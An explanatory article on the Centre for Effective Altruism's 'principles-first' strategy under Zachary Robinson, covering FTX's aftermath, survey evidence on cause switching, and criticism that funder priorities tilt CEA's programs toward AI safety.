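# The Centre for Effective Altruism's principles-first strategy and the place of AI risk in effective altruism

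## Effective altruism, CEA and the growth of AI work before 2024

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others, and acting on the results. The name also refers to the community around that project. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs much of the community's shared infrastructure, including its main conferences and online forum. In August 2024 Zachary Robinson, CEA's new chief executive, announced that CEA would stay "principles-first", meaning that it would promote EA's approach to choosing how to help rather than any single cause. By then, a great many people who used that approach had concluded that they should work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence.

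### How people in EA choose a cause

In EA, a cause area is a problem that people work on or fund. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our mission* gives global poverty, factory farming and existential risk as examples. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Of these risks, people in EA worry most about advanced AI and engineered pandemics. AI safety is the work of preventing advanced AI from causing serious harm, and it includes technical research and policy.

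People in effective altruism (EA) try to decide which problem to fund before they look for a charity, a step they call cause prioritisation. Most donors start with a cause, such as malaria, and then look for a good charity working on it. Stanford EA's *What is Effective Altruism?*, a student group's introduction, gives the usual test, which is to look for problems that are large, neglected by others and possible to make progress on. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Core EA principles* calls these criteria importance, neglectedness and tractability, and warns that they often conflict because important problems tend to be crowded already and neglected ones tend to be hard to make progress on.

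Two other ideas on CEA's list are important to the argument about AI. One is judging actions by their expected value, so a 10% chance of saving 100 lives is better than the certainty of saving five because it saves ten on average. The other is impartiality, which CEA extends across time as well as distance, so a person born in 2300 counts as much as a neighbour.

On this reasoning, if advanced AI could kill everyone, lowering the chance of that by one in a million is worth about 8,000 lives in expectation, counting only the eight billion people alive now. Counting future generations makes the figure vastly larger, and longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, relies on this. But anyone who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) within a couple of decades has reason enough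 to worry about AI for the sake of people already living. The problem also looked neglected, since very few people worked on it for most of the 2010s. The case is weakest on tractability. A malaria charity can run trials and count deaths averted, but nobody can measure whether a research grant cut the risk by one in a million, did nothing, or made matters worse. Some people in EA stayed with global health or animal welfare for that reason. Others thought the danger improbable, or did not accept that people who may never exist should weigh so heavily.

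### CEA, its parent charity and its main funder

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) developed in Oxford in the early 2010s. It runs the EA Global conferences, supports hundreds of student and city groups, moderates the EA Forum, handles problems within the community and deals with the press. CEA's *What is CEA?* now also lists grantmaking, because CEA took in EA Funds, a set of donor-supported funds, in July 2025. CEA had 34 staff at the start of 2024. It says it does not control the community and can run these spaces without "an organizational stance on which cause or strategy is most effective".

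In 2023 CEA was legally part of Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one British and one American, that also included the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, the donation-pledge organisation Giving What We Can, and EA Funds. The boards of the two charities governed CEA and appointed its head. CEA began to separate from them in 2024 and now has its own legal entities in both countries.

Most of CEA's money came from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest EA-aligned funder, which gave to many causes. According to the EA Forum's *Centre for Effective Altruism* entry, CEA had received over $34.7 million from Open Philanthropy by August 2022, and nearly $14 million from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. CEA declined to rank causes, but Robinson (2024), in *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA*, wrote that the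 majority of its funding came from Open Philanthropy's team for global catastrophic risks, which concentrates on dangers from emerging technologies.

### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was one of EA's largest donors and its most famous adherent. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, FTX could not pay them, and the company filed for bankruptcy. A year later a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

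The Future Fund's money disappeared at once, and so did the belief from the FTX years that money was "functionally infinite", as *Stewardship*, CEA's later two-year strategy, put it (Robinson and Howie, 2025). EA organisations, including CEA, had often not learned to raise funds because they could always go to Open Philanthropy or FTX. By November 2023, CEA expected a $3.6 million funding shortfall for the following year, according to its *Blog*.

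Max Dalton resigned as CEA's executive director in February 2023, after four years in charge. In *Transitioning to an advisory role*, he explained that since November 2022 the job had changed from building a team, which he loved, to handling media attention, stakeholders and lawyers at unpredictable hours. His mental health had suffered badly.

People within EA disagreed about how much the scandal had hurt its reputation. Ben West, who took over as interim managing director that April, pointed to polling by the research group Rethink Priorities in which most people still did not know what EA was. A commenter under *Announcing CEA's Interim Managing Director* disagreed, saying that EA was in "existential danger", faced a sexual harassment scandal as well as the fraud, and had morale at an all-time low. The two views can be reconciled, because people who have never heard of a movement cannot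 think much worse of it, but the staff, donors and prospective recruits on whom CEA depended had all heard of EA. Robinson and Howie later described EA as having spent more than two years in a "defensive crouch". They also reported provisional data suggesting that the community was still larger in 2025 than in 2021, before the FTX boom.

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy. Concern about AI soon reached a far wider audience, while the EA name had become a liability. This gave people who cared mostly about AI a reason to recruit for that cause directly, without involving EA. People in EA call this cause-specific field-building, and "principles-first" came into use largely as the name for the alternative.

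### "Principles-first" before 2024

The idea behind CEA's principles-first strategy predates the name. In March 2017, in *Introducing CEA's Guiding Principles*, William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded CEA, set out CEA's five guiding principles: commitment to others, a scientific mindset, openness, integrity and a collaborative spirit. Under openness, he described a community "united by our commitment to these principles, not to a specific cause" (MacAskill, 2017). He had originally proposed a statement agreed by all of EA and a panel to make recommendations about violations, but people objected that this would concentrate influence, invite squabbling and create an official "EA view". CEA therefore published the principles as its own understanding of EA and invited others to endorse them, which nine organisations did.

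MacAskill hoped that the document would keep EA from being reduced to one of its parts. His example, in 2017, was that people might come to think that EA meant earning money to give to charities backed by randomised trials, "and nothing else". This example concerned global health and did not mention AI.

CEA held to this neutrality through several changes of plan. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA's 2018 strategy* (2018) stressed uncertainty about which moral theory is correct and which problems deserve work. Dalton (2020), in *CEA's Plans for 2021*, gave the mission as building a community of students and professionals "acting on EA principles". The principles themselves shifted, though. CEA's later list of core principles has four entries:

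- scope sensitivity, or treating the saving of a thousand lives as far more important than the saving of ten
- impartiality
- scout mindset, or trying to find the truth instead of defending one's own ideas
- recognition of tradeoffs

Integrity and collaborative spirit are not among them. But the older five principles stayed on CEA's website, in *What is effective altruism?*, and a CEA staff member conceded on the EA Forum that using "principles" for different things in different places was confusing, even to staff. Some people preferred to think of EA as a university, which needs no list of principles and is a place for intellectual exploration and research that also produces practical results.

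The term was in use by April 2023, when a notice about CEA's search for a new head described one adviser's approach as "principles first", meaning "relatively cause agnostic". That December, the EA Infrastructure Fund, one of the EA Funds and then separate from CEA, published a fuller definition. In a footnote to *EA Infrastructure Fund's Plan to Focus on Principles-First EA*, Zhang, Parikh and Barnes (2023) defined the term as focusing on people who want to improve the world impartially and as much as possible, "without presupposing specific empirical beliefs about the world". Their examples of such beliefs were AGI timelines (how soon AGI will arrive) and shrimp sentience (whether shrimp can feel). Someone sure that AGI is five years away will probably work on AI, while someone sure that shrimp suffer may well work on the welfare of farmed shrimp. The fund wanted to support people before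 they had settled such questions, and to help them settle them well.

It also had a practical motive. Since the start of 2020 the fund had made 499 grants worth about $18.9 million, for purposes including local EA groups, AI safety retreats and global health fundraisers. Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, found it hard to say what the grants as a whole were meant to achieve. Fund managers had to weigh, for instance, a career spent helping people alive today against one spent on the long-term future. Parikh also thought that EA had shifted from nurturing a community towards recruitment, and had recently done little to identify new problems worth working on.

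Under the new rule, research comparing causes would qualify for the Infrastructure Fund, as would EA groups and general careers advice. An introductory website on AI safety would not, nor would a community group devoted to AI safety or animal welfare, however good it was. The plan included the example of a hypothetical group for professionals in an American technology hub. The Infrastructure Fund should support the group if its members discussed EA broadly, but if they mostly discussed AI safety, the group should apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, a sister fund for longtermist work.

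This goes well beyond what MacAskill had asked for in 2017. An organisation open to every cause can still run many AI events if its reasoning favours them, but under the Infrastructure Fund's rule it would have to leave those events to others. Both positions could be called "principles-first", and nobody had the authority to choose between them. When EA Forum readers asked where they could read about the concept, someone pointed them to the fund's plan but could offer no canonical definition, and the footnote's drafter said it would be mortifying if that wording became one. Robinson asked colleagues who had been at CEA longer than he had, and found no consensus on what the phrase meant.

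### The search for a new chief executive

The search for Dalton's successor could easily have led CEA to drop the idea. The boards of Effective Ventures appointed Dalton himself, Michelle Hutchinson and Claire Zabel to run the search. Dalton, Hutchinson and Zabel (2023) said in *Suggest candidates for CEA's next Executive Director* that they were "open to and enthusiastic about" candidates who wanted significant changes, such as concentrating on particular causes, closing programs or spinning them off, aiming for a mass movement or for something more selective, or changing CEA's name. They thought that organisations do better under a leader with a strong vision and the freedom to pursue it, and that other uses of CEA, such as community-building for a single cause, could turn out to do more good than its existing work.

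*Progress report on CEA's search for a new CEO* (Dalton, 2023) reported that by the end of August 2023 the search committee had received over 400 nominations, approached more than 150 people and taken over 25 applications. About 20 applicants wrote a strategic vision for CEA. Some proposed fairly radical changes, while around half stayed closer to the status quo. Dalton added that some of the leading candidates wanted big changes, so a CEA devoted to AI safety, or one with a different name, was a real possibility that autumn.

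In late December the boards announced that they had chosen Robinson. He was then running the American half of Effective Ventures, whose board made the final decision without him, and he had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. He also sat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had a role in governing the AI company Anthropic. Several forum users warmly welcomed the choice. Another thought well of him but worried that his ties to CEA's main funder would make CEA less independent, and that his link to Anthropic would make it harder for people in EA to criticise the company. One user complained that such an elaborate search had ended with the obvious insider.

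Forum readers also wanted to know Robinson's views, because he had published little about them. He promised to write some posts as he got up to speed. He moved to CEA in mid-February 2024.

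## CEA's case for putting principles before causes

Robinson published the promised account of his views on 20 August 2024, six months after he joined CEA. He planned no big change of direction. "EA is not AI safety; EA is not longtermism," he wrote, and it was not effective giving either. He valued EA for the question of how best to help others and for its tools for working on that question. He said his idea of "principles-first" might differ from his predecessor's, and he gave examples from CEA's recent work rather than a history of the phrase.

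### The four principles

Robinson rested his case on the four core principles that CEA already listed.

Scope sensitivity means giving weight to how much good an action does. If one program would save ten lives and another would save a thousand at the same cost, a donor should base her choice on that difference, not on how well each program is presented.

Robinson wrote that impartiality applies to "the resources we choose to devote to helping others", so a parent can still feed her own child first. But if she sets aside £1,000 for charity, she should send it where the need is greatest, even if the people there live far away and look nothing like her. In practice, Robinson wrote, this often means helping people in low-income countries, animals and future generations.

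A charity founder shows scout mindset if she runs a trial of her own program, finds no effect, publishes the result and closes the program. Recognition of tradeoffs starts from the fact that money and time are limited. A funder who admires two projects but can pay for only one has to rank them, and giving the money to whoever applied first is a careless way of ranking them.

On the EA Forum, a user called Arepo thought the principles were closer to "applause lights", phrases that win approval without committing anybody to anything, and asked what recognising tradeoffs would involve doing. Arepo also suspected that scope sensitivity was just a part of impartiality. I think most donors would decide on reflection that this is wrong, because somebody can care equally about every stranger and still give no more to save a thousand of them than to save ten. The complaint about vagueness is harder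 to dismiss, because two people can accept all four principles and still fund different things, such as malaria nets and AI research. This openness was what appealed to Robinson, but it means that nobody can infer CEA's plans from the principles alone.

Integrity mattered a great deal to Robinson, but he left it off the list because he thought many other communities would claim it too, so it did little to distinguish EA. Arepo wanted transparency included. Robinson replied that transparency was a way of reaching goals and that its value varied. The charity evaluator GiveWell needs it to win donors' trust, he said, while a biosecurity group could do harm by publishing dangerous information.

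### Principles-first, but not principles-only

Robinson did not want CEA to be "principles only". He wrote that EA is a group of people doing good as well as thinking about it, and that newcomers need concrete problems to apply the principles to. CEA therefore has to choose which problems to present, because time on a conference's main stage and in an introductory course is limited.

CEA also had the largest events team in EA, and could run specialist meetings far better than experts in the field could have without its help. It had supported two summits on existential security and one on effective giving. Robinson wanted CEA to be an ally to people who worked directly on a cause, whether or not they were interested in EA. He worried that the community had been too insular and perhaps dismissive of outside expertise.

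This is a looser policy than the EA Infrastructure Fund's, which excluded groups devoted to a single cause. Robinson asked only that CEA's programs promote the principles more than any one answer. EA Forum moderators, for instance, do not accept or reject posts based on the cause they favour. EA Global admissions staff look at how well applicants understand and act on the principles, and an applicant with an unusual cause can get in by making a good case for it. Robinson's test is a matter of degree, and he did not say at what point a program would fail it.

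### Reaching people whom a single cause would miss

Some people ask how to do more good with their careers or money before they care about any particular cause. Robinson worried that outreach for a single cause would never get their attention. He wrote that EA had attracted thousands of them, and that a set of ideas that can do this is hard to rebuild once lost.

Robinson's best example was himself. A friend spent years trying to interest him in AI safety, without success and without ever mentioning EA. Then the friend told him that Open Philanthropy, which he had never heard of, was hiring. Robinson, a former management consultant, was working at a start-up, and he told the recruiter that he did not want to specialise in one subject. But he liked the idea of a career helping others as much as he could. At Open Philanthropy he worked as a researcher and managed grant programs in human health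 and farm animal welfare. He still saw AI safety as "a delusion of privileged tech bros" who had found a theoretical risk that made their own work seem important.

Many hours of conversation changed his mind. It mattered to him that the people he disagreed with were often vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the global poor, and not just engineers hoping to get rich. He could believe they were trying to answer the same question as him.

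In one respect, this story is weak support for neutrality between causes. Robinson entered through EA's principles and became worried about AI, so a funder who cared only about AI could also want to fund that route. Robinson seems to have seen the problem. He wrote that he hoped CEA's work would help humanity navigate advanced AI, but that he had other reasons for promoting EA, since people inspired by it also did valuable work for animals and human health.

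He does not seem unusual in having come for the ideas. In the winter of 2023–24, researchers surveyed roughly 600 people in the community. Most of those who answered a question about what got them involved said that EA's ideas had mattered more than its causes. The researchers also asked whether people would have joined if EA had paid little attention to the causes they then cared about most. About 57% thought it at least probable that they would have, and about 32% thought they probably would not have.

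These answers come only from people who joined. Someone who cared about AI but found EA off-putting would not have filled in the survey, so the figures don't measure which kind of outreach misses more people. Robinson granted that some people are unmoved by abstract arguments but get excited about a specific cause. The 32% also help explain why he did not want CEA to talk about principles alone.

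### Changing course as the world changes

Robinson also thought that a community organised around principles could change its priorities as people learned more. He credited scout mindset and attention to neglected problems for some of EA's best work, including its campaigns for farmed animals and its early interest in pandemics and AI safety. People who had organised around malaria in 2012 would have had no particular reason to look into any of these.

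He also thought that a community focused purely on making AI safe would be much less able to deal with other problems that new technology might bring, such as how to govern a world with AGI or whether digital minds can have experiences that matter morally.

The historical half of this argument is stronger, since EA did take up AI safety when few others had. It is less clear that an AI-only community would be slow to notice digital minds, since its members would already work on AI systems and be closer to the subject than most global health specialists. Still, the broader community has shown some interest in digital minds. In 2024 the EA Forum held a debate week on AI welfare, and according to the *AI Welfare Debate Week retrospective*, 558 people voted, against a target of 50.

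### Learning from people with other causes

The last benefit Robinson claimed was that people working on different causes learn from each other. AI safety campaigners had asked experienced animal welfare advocates for advice on regulation and on pressing AI companies to adopt safety measures voluntarily. The animal advocates had already persuaded many food companies to give up eggs from caged hens. Robinson doubted that the two groups would have worked together without EA. He gave one public example and said he knew of others in private.

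Robinson thought that mixing also made people reason better. If somebody who shares your values has reached a different conclusion, you have a reason to re-examine your own. A person recruited by an anti-malaria campaign may never meet anyone who accepts her reasons for caring about malaria but still thinks she should work on something else. He wrote that hundreds of people in EA had tested one another's ideas and changed the focus of their work as a result.

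### What the data on changing causes can support

In a footnote to that claim, Robinson went further and put the number of people who had changed cause at "at least in the thousands". He based this on Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, in which 42% of the 1,944 people who answered the question said they prioritised a different cause from the one they favoured when they first got involved.

That is about 810 people. For 2,000 people to have switched at the same rate, the community would have needed some 4,800 members, which is a realistic size for a movement with hundreds of local groups. But the rate is probably lower among people who didn't take the survey. Rethink Priorities found that highly engaged people were more likely to have switched, and people who skip a long survey about EA are probably less engaged than those who complete it. Robinson's "thousands" is therefore plausible,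 but it is an extrapolation.

A bigger problem is that Robinson's conclusion goes beyond what people told Rethink Priorities. People can change their minds about which cause matters most without changing their work, and the question on switching did not establish why they had changed their minds. Someone who read a book alone and became worried about pandemics would count as a switcher, as would someone who took a job at an AI safety organisation and later came to believe in its mission. Neither would necessarily have had their ideas tested by a friend who favoured a different cause.

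Of the people who had switched causes and described their old priority, 57% had started with global poverty and 11% with climate change. Rethink Priorities did not ask directly which cause they had switched to, but it could compare their answers with other parts of the survey. When made to choose one broad area, just over half of the switchers chose the long-term future and catastrophic risks. Among everyone who chose that area, 55% had changed cause since joining, compared with only 16% of those who chose global poverty. People who had started with poverty or animal welfare were more likely to have moved to AI than to any other single cause, though well under half had done so.

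*Have EA priorities changed over time* compared the answers that one small group gave in 2015 and again in 2017, so it didn't rely on people's memory of what they used to believe. Over those two years, 9.24% of the group stopped rating poverty as a top or near-top priority, about twice the 4.89% who started rating it that way. AI had the largest net gain of any cause, at 29 people.

I know of no newer figure than the 42% for how many people switch. The published results on causes from the 2022 and 2024 surveys cover what the community prioritises. Respondents in 2024 tended to agree mildly that they had learned a lot from people in EA who prioritised other causes, which is closer to what Robinson had in mind. According to the *AI Welfare Debate Week retrospective*, 53 users changed their vote during the Forum's debate week. That is roughly one voter in ten, though changing a vote on a website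 takes much less commitment than leaving a job.

People in EA have moved towards the cause that the community already favours, which shows that joining for one cause does not lock them into it. This supports Robinson's claim about adaptability. The shift is much weaker evidence that people correct one another's mistakes. If the arguments for working on AI are good and people in EA weigh arguments well, many of them should move towards AI. But the survey results would look the same if people moved because the best-paid jobs, the grants and the admired speakers were all in AI.

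The community's views can also shift because people leave. In 2019, disagreement over causes was the second most common reason people gave for having become less interested in EA. If those who care most about global poverty leave, the remaining members will seem more convinced about AI even if no one has changed their mind. Recruitment has a similar effect. New members in 2018 to 2020 were far more sympathetic to longtermist causes than new members in 2015, so part of the shift came from people who held these views before anyone in EA had much chance to persuade them.

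Better evidence would come from following people from the time they join, including those who quit, and asking what changed their minds. It would be especially useful to know how often people who arrive worried about AI end up in global health or animal welfare, and what happens to their careers when they do.

### A place in the portfolio

Robinson wrote that he had no confidence in "sweeping claims" that his approach was better or worse than recruiting for a single cause. He argued that organisations such as CEA, 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy should, between them, try several approaches, as an investor holds several kinds of asset. People could argue about how much should go to each, but he found it "extremely likely" that promoting EA's principles deserved some share.

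The claim is modest and hard to disagree with, since it requires only that the first few million dollars spent on a general EA community do more good than the last few million spent on recruiting for AI safety. It therefore settles very little, because a portfolio with 5% in principles would satisfy it and so would one with 60%. It also doesn't show that CEA should do the work. Robinson said only that promoting the principles had long been CEA's mission and that it already had the staff and programs for it. This is a fair reason not to change direction, but it would have favoured the status quo whatever CEA had been doing.

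He also conceded four reasons why it might be better to put more into specific causes, or to let EA split into separate parts:

- The EA community has real problems. Robinson thought there was merit in criticisms of its lack of diversity, its echo chambers and its conflicts of interest.
- A large, connected community shares its risks. A scandal involving somebody in AI safety can damage animal welfare activists, and people may criticise an AI researcher for not being vegan.
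- Some people take the principles too far, by trying to maximise one thing at the expense of everything else or by working themselves into the ground.
- Certain causes may simply matter much more than others. If so, it could be better to build expertise and relationships in those fields directly.

Robinson was sympathetic to all four, but concluded that "we should improve EA, not abandon it". He did not see the community as fatally flawed, and he knew of no comparable community without flaws.

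That answer works best against complaints about EA's culture, which CEA can try to fix. It does little about shared risk. Separate communities for AI, animals and global health would have flaws too, but each would be harmed only by its own, whereas FTX's collapse hurt EA as a whole. The answer also doesn't address the possibility that one cause matters far more than the rest. Improving EA would not resolve that objection, because it depends on how dangerous AI is and how soon.

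### "CEA's team, not its customers"

Some people had suggested that when CEA did choose among causes, it should divide its attention in proportion to each cause's support in surveys of EA members. Robinson disagreed for two reasons. This approach would give everyone's opinion equal weight, although some people have thought about the question far more than others and many will change their minds later. It would also assume that CEA exists to serve the community. "I view the community as CEA's team, not its customers," he wrote. CEA's aim was to do good in the world, and satisfying members was often a means to that.

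This line annoyed people more than anything else in the post. Arepo thought it sounded like a way of never having to answer criticism from the community. Another commenter pointed out that four of CEA's five programs (events, groups, online work and community health) do good by serving people in EA, often for free or at a discount. The commenter saw members as customers in the same way that parishioners are customers of a church, and argued that CEA should change its name if it won't serve them. A former CEA employee disagreed, pointing out that CEA is named for effective altruism, not effective altruists.

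One of the founders of EA Global, who had since helped run the discussion site LessWrong, objected on different grounds. The founder argued that CEA had much of its power because people saw it as representing the community and trusted it to solve coordination problems. CEA had taken over an earlier conference, the EA Summit, from an organisation called Leverage because both sides thought EA should have one central annual gathering. In the founder's view, CEA took on a duty to the people who gave it that position when it accepted it.

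Another commenter argued that the duty varied by program. Anyone can put on a rival conference, so CEA should be free to favour whichever causes it likes at its own, if it makes room for other people's events around it. But a university can usually sustain only one EA group, so whoever chooses which group to sponsor is deciding for everybody. This seems to me the most sensible position in the thread. It would let CEA use its own judgement in setting EA Global's agenda, but hold it to a stricter standard on the EA Forum and in student groups, where competitors have less room.

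Robinson replied that he had meant almost the opposite of what people heard. He said that teammates listen closely to one another, and that CEA's goals nearly always match those of engaged members. When they differ, CEA would stick to its mission. He suggested putting the analogy aside for the moment.

Whether the members are customers or a team matters in practice when their priorities differ greatly from CEA's. Such a gap is a fault in the service if they are customers, but on a team it is a disagreement among colleagues, and CEA can reasonably follow its own priorities.

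CEA's principles-first approach favoured AI safety in 2024. Robinson acknowledged that it had received more attention than any other cause when CEA had to choose. He expected this to continue, though he wrote that the balance might shift and that he sometimes worried it could go too far. The influences on CEA's choices all favoured this emphasis. Its main funder paid chiefly for work on catastrophic risks, and the experts it consulted also leaned towards that work. In an informal 2023 survey, CEA's staff named about five key priorities on average, most often reducing existential risk, followed by safety from existential risks due to AI. Robinson ranked AI well above other existential risks, and also cared about it for reasons other than extinction. He had promised a community that people working on any of the main causes would find valuable, but not that CEA would give those causes equal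 attention.

### Stewardship and the March 2025 strategy

In March 2025, Robinson and his chief of staff, Oscar Howie, set out CEA's plans for the next two years and the alternatives it had rejected. CEA would not wind down, break up or change its name. They wrote that it would take a principles-first approach "rather than becoming an AI org" or reorganising around any other cause. The August post had compared principles with single causes in general, using malaria as its example of single-cause recruitment. In March, Robinson and Howie named AI, the alternative that people actually had in mind.

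Robinson and Howie added no new argument for the choice, which they described as "a doubling down on the status quo", but they sounded surer of it. In August, Robinson had made no sweeping claims that his approach was better than its rivals. Now they wrote that no other set of principles had the same potential to transform work on the world's most pressing problems. One can believe this and still want a mixed portfolio, but it is a much stronger claim than the portfolio argument needed.

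The new element was stewardship, which Robinson had introduced at EA Global in London the previous year. Robinson and Howie defined it as taking more responsibility for helping the EA community reach its potential, and for raising that potential. Before Robinson arrived, CEA had concentrated on infrastructure and support, and left much of the community's direction to others. As a steward, it would also set common goals, such as growth, and look after things that benefit everyone in EA but no single organisation has much reason to pay for, such as EA's reputation. It would also help coordinate the search for new donors so that the community depended less on Open Philanthropy.

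Robinson and Howie distinguished stewardship from ownership. CEA could not make decisions that everybody else had to follow, and it did not want to be EA's only leader. If other people ran good forums or conferences, CEA would celebrate that. But it would no longer assume that somebody else would act. When something needed doing, staff should feel a "heroic responsibility" to see that it got done, whether they did it themselves or helped another organisation do it.

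Robinson and Howie restated the argument about teams and customers more firmly. "We exist to serve the world, not the EA community," they wrote. CEA would accept friction with others in the community if it thought the greater good required it, and would step in where it believed it could do better than those already doing the work. They expected that helping the community would nearly always be the best way for CEA to do good, and promised to keep asking for feedback.

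Members can therefore give their views but have no vote. A steward normally looks after something on behalf of someone else, and the EA Global founder had argued in 2024 that CEA held its position on the community's behalf. Robinson and Howie accepted more responsibility for the community but said they answered to the world. People outside the community have no practical way to object to how CEA runs a conference.

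The policy was unchanged a year later. In *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), Robinson and Howie, writing in Robinson's voice, called the return to principles-first "the first major strategic decision of my tenure". By then stewardship had also changed CEA itself. The merger with EA Funds, which Robinson and Howie counted as a step towards diversifying EA's funding, had brought in the Infrastructure Fund, with its stricter idea of "principles-first", and two funds that exist to support particular causes, the Animal Welfare Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund.

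## The criticism that the label hides how much goes to AI

A forum commenter called Jason compared CEA to a hypothetical "Center for Medical Studies" that gets about 80% of its money from a group interested only in cardiology. The center hires a lot of cardiologists, pushes medical students towards cardiology residencies and devotes one whole edition of its main research conference to the heart. Jason did not object to any of these activities, but he thought that such an organisation should not use a name that implies a balanced view of medicine, and that it should make "very very clear" that it does not speak for the medical community.

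In August 2024, another commenter, AGB, quoted the comparison under Robinson's post. The comparison fitted CEA closely. Most of CEA's money came from Open Philanthropy's team for global catastrophic risks (GCR), and earlier that year CEA had run an EA Global on those risks in the San Francisco Bay Area. At the 2023 EA Global conferences, a third of the main-stage content covered matters common to all causes. Of the rest, 64% was about existential risk, 21% about global health and development and 15% about animal welfare.

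Someone can accept Jason's criticism and still think that AI work deserves all the money it gets. A student who joins a group under the name "effective altruism" expects help in comparing causes. If the conference she attends is mostly about AI, she will assume that people compared the causes and chose AI. She won't guess that a donor was willing to pay for conferences about AI but nobody was willing to pay for ones about malaria. The phrase "principles-first" could make this worse, because it suggests that the emphasis on AI comes from reasoning alone.

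The medical comparison is imperfect because people in EA have no agreed measure of how much each cause matters, and they disagree about the right balance between causes. Doctors can measure how much illness each disease causes, so anyone can check whether a medical centre has given cardiology too much room. But even a general medical centre might well give most of its conference to one virus during a pandemic, and nobody would call its name misleading. Similarly, if EA's principles do favour AI, an honest principles-first organisation could end up with a program mostly about AI. The criticism therefore depends on whether money, as well as argument, produced the emphasis on AI.

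### From the grant to the agenda

Robinson described the most direct influence, writing that he would probably feel it was wrong to spend the GCR team's money on a conference purely about animal welfare. CEA also had to show progress on the measures its funders cared about if it wanted further grants. He was interested in running more events on animal welfare and global health, but he thought that other funders might pay less for community-building, that his team had limited time, and that some staff might not be keen.

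CEA gave three reasons for the theme of the Bay Area conference: its funder's priorities, its own interest in trying single-cause events, and the kind of people who had come to earlier conferences there. In 2025, CEA went back to holding the conference without a theme.

Jason thought funding also had a less direct effect, because the grants CEA can win influence who wants to work there. An events organiser who cares most about malaria may see that CEA can pay for an AI summit but not a malaria one and look for a job elsewhere, while someone worried about AI applies. Robinson listed staff opinions as a separate influence on CEA's choices, but if Jason is right, some of the staff are there because of what the funder supports. Those staff then help decide which outside experts CEA should trust, so Open Philanthropy's priorities can affect a conference's agenda without Open Philanthropy giving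 any instructions.

CEA's emphasis can affect what the whole community believes because of its role in conferences, groups and the EA Forum. Jason pointed out that existential risk did not become more important in the abstract when Sam Bankman-Fried started giving money away, or less important when his fraud came to light. He accepted that people may reasonably spend more on training for a cause with richer donors, but thought it was a mistake to conclude from the larger budget that the cause matters more.

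Jason's account is plausible, but he offered no evidence of how large the effect is. Open Philanthropy may instead have funded CEA because people at both organisations had already reached similar views. Jason's worry would be much weaker if CEA got half its money from global health donors and its conferences stayed the same.

### How deference can feed on itself

CEA has also deferred somewhat to people in key roles at EA organisations and to experts on particular causes. Robinson thought that relying on the combined view of well-informed people showed some humility, since CEA has little expertise of its own in comparing causes. But he also worried that it could create an echo chamber. He gave the example of the Meta Coordination Forum, an invitation-only meeting for people who lead EA organisations.

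Suppose that 60 of 100 people at the meeting say that existential risk is the top priority. Because of this result, the organisers invite more people who work on existential risk the next year, and 75 of 100 then give the same answer. A consensus seems to be forming, although nobody has changed their mind. CEA can then cite the new survey when it plans its next event.

Robinson did not think it essential to settle how much weight the experts deserved, because the staff, the funder and the experts all favoured existential risk. This is the weakest step in his account, because agreement among three judges is strong evidence only if they judged separately. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If all three agree, the chance that they are right is about 93% if they judged independently, but only 70% if two of them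 copied the third. CEA's staff, funder and chosen experts must fall somewhere in between, and Jason's point about hiring suggests that they are less independent than they look.

Robinson conceded in a footnote that both kinds of adviser have drawbacks. Experts on comparing causes may be people who enjoy esoteric conclusions, and highly engaged members may be the ones who already agreed with prevailing ideas. David Moss, who works on the EA Survey at Rethink Priorities, asked whether the wider community's views should still count if CEA gave more weight to people who had thought harder about causes. Robinson said they should, as one piece of evidence among many, but warned of self-fulfilling prophecies here too. If CEA runs events for one cause and donors pay for jobs in it, people who favour that cause will find it easier to become highly engaged.

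Moss shared the concern, but expected CEA's staff, donors and chosen experts to be even more narrowly selected. He is probably right. A community survey has some of the same bias, but it at least includes people whom CEA did not hire or invite.

### Notices, guardrails and a new name

The easiest of Jason's remedies was for CEA to tell people, especially newcomers, when it emphasises a cause for practical reasons. For instance, the host of an introductory event could mention that there are more talks on AI partly because a donor pays for them, so that newcomers can take that into account.

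Jason also wanted CEA to identify the infrastructure the whole community relies on and publish guardrails to protect it from funders' preferences. He only sketched this part, but one guardrail he suggested was that nobody should judge community organisers by the causes their members choose. If an organiser loses her grant because her best students went to work on malaria, other organisers will soon learn to talk more about AI. Jason did not object to funders recruiting people for work on existential risk, so long as they did so openly and did not present it as general EA.

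That rule might be awkward for CEA. Robinson told commenters that in recent years CEA had put the most emphasis on how many people made positive career changes because of its programs. He treated people's satisfaction with an event as useful information, but not as the goal. This makes sense for an organisation that wants to help the world, but somebody has to decide which career changes are positive. If the main funder cares most about catastrophic risks, a move into farm animal welfare may do little to help CEA win its next grant.

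Jason thought that a change of name would be "a good start". Another forum user, Gemma, argued that CEA and Ambitious Impact, which helps people start new charities, were "named the wrong way around". She thought "effective" implies strong evidence, the kind a new charity needs to beat the benchmarks of the evaluator GiveWell, while "ambitious impact" suggests something more speculative. Her complaint would still apply if CEA divided its attention evenly among several speculative causes, whereas Jason's might not.

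CEA ruled out a new name in its March 2025 strategy. A different name would stop people from expecting balance among causes, but the same funder would still pay for much of the shared infrastructure, and a university with room for one EA group would still have only one.

### The earlier call for a stated scope

Robinson wrote his August 2024 post partly in response to people who wanted EA organisations to be clear about what they cover. Joey Savoie, a co-founder of Charity Entrepreneurship (since renamed Ambitious Impact), had made that request in his 2023 post *EA organizations should have a transparent scope*. His argument was mainly practical. People in EA look for gaps to fill, so if an organisation seems to cover more than it does, others stay out of the areas it only appears to cover, and donors cut their funding for those areas. Recruits may go to what they think is the main organisation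 for their interest, find nothing there and drop out. Others feel misled by EA.

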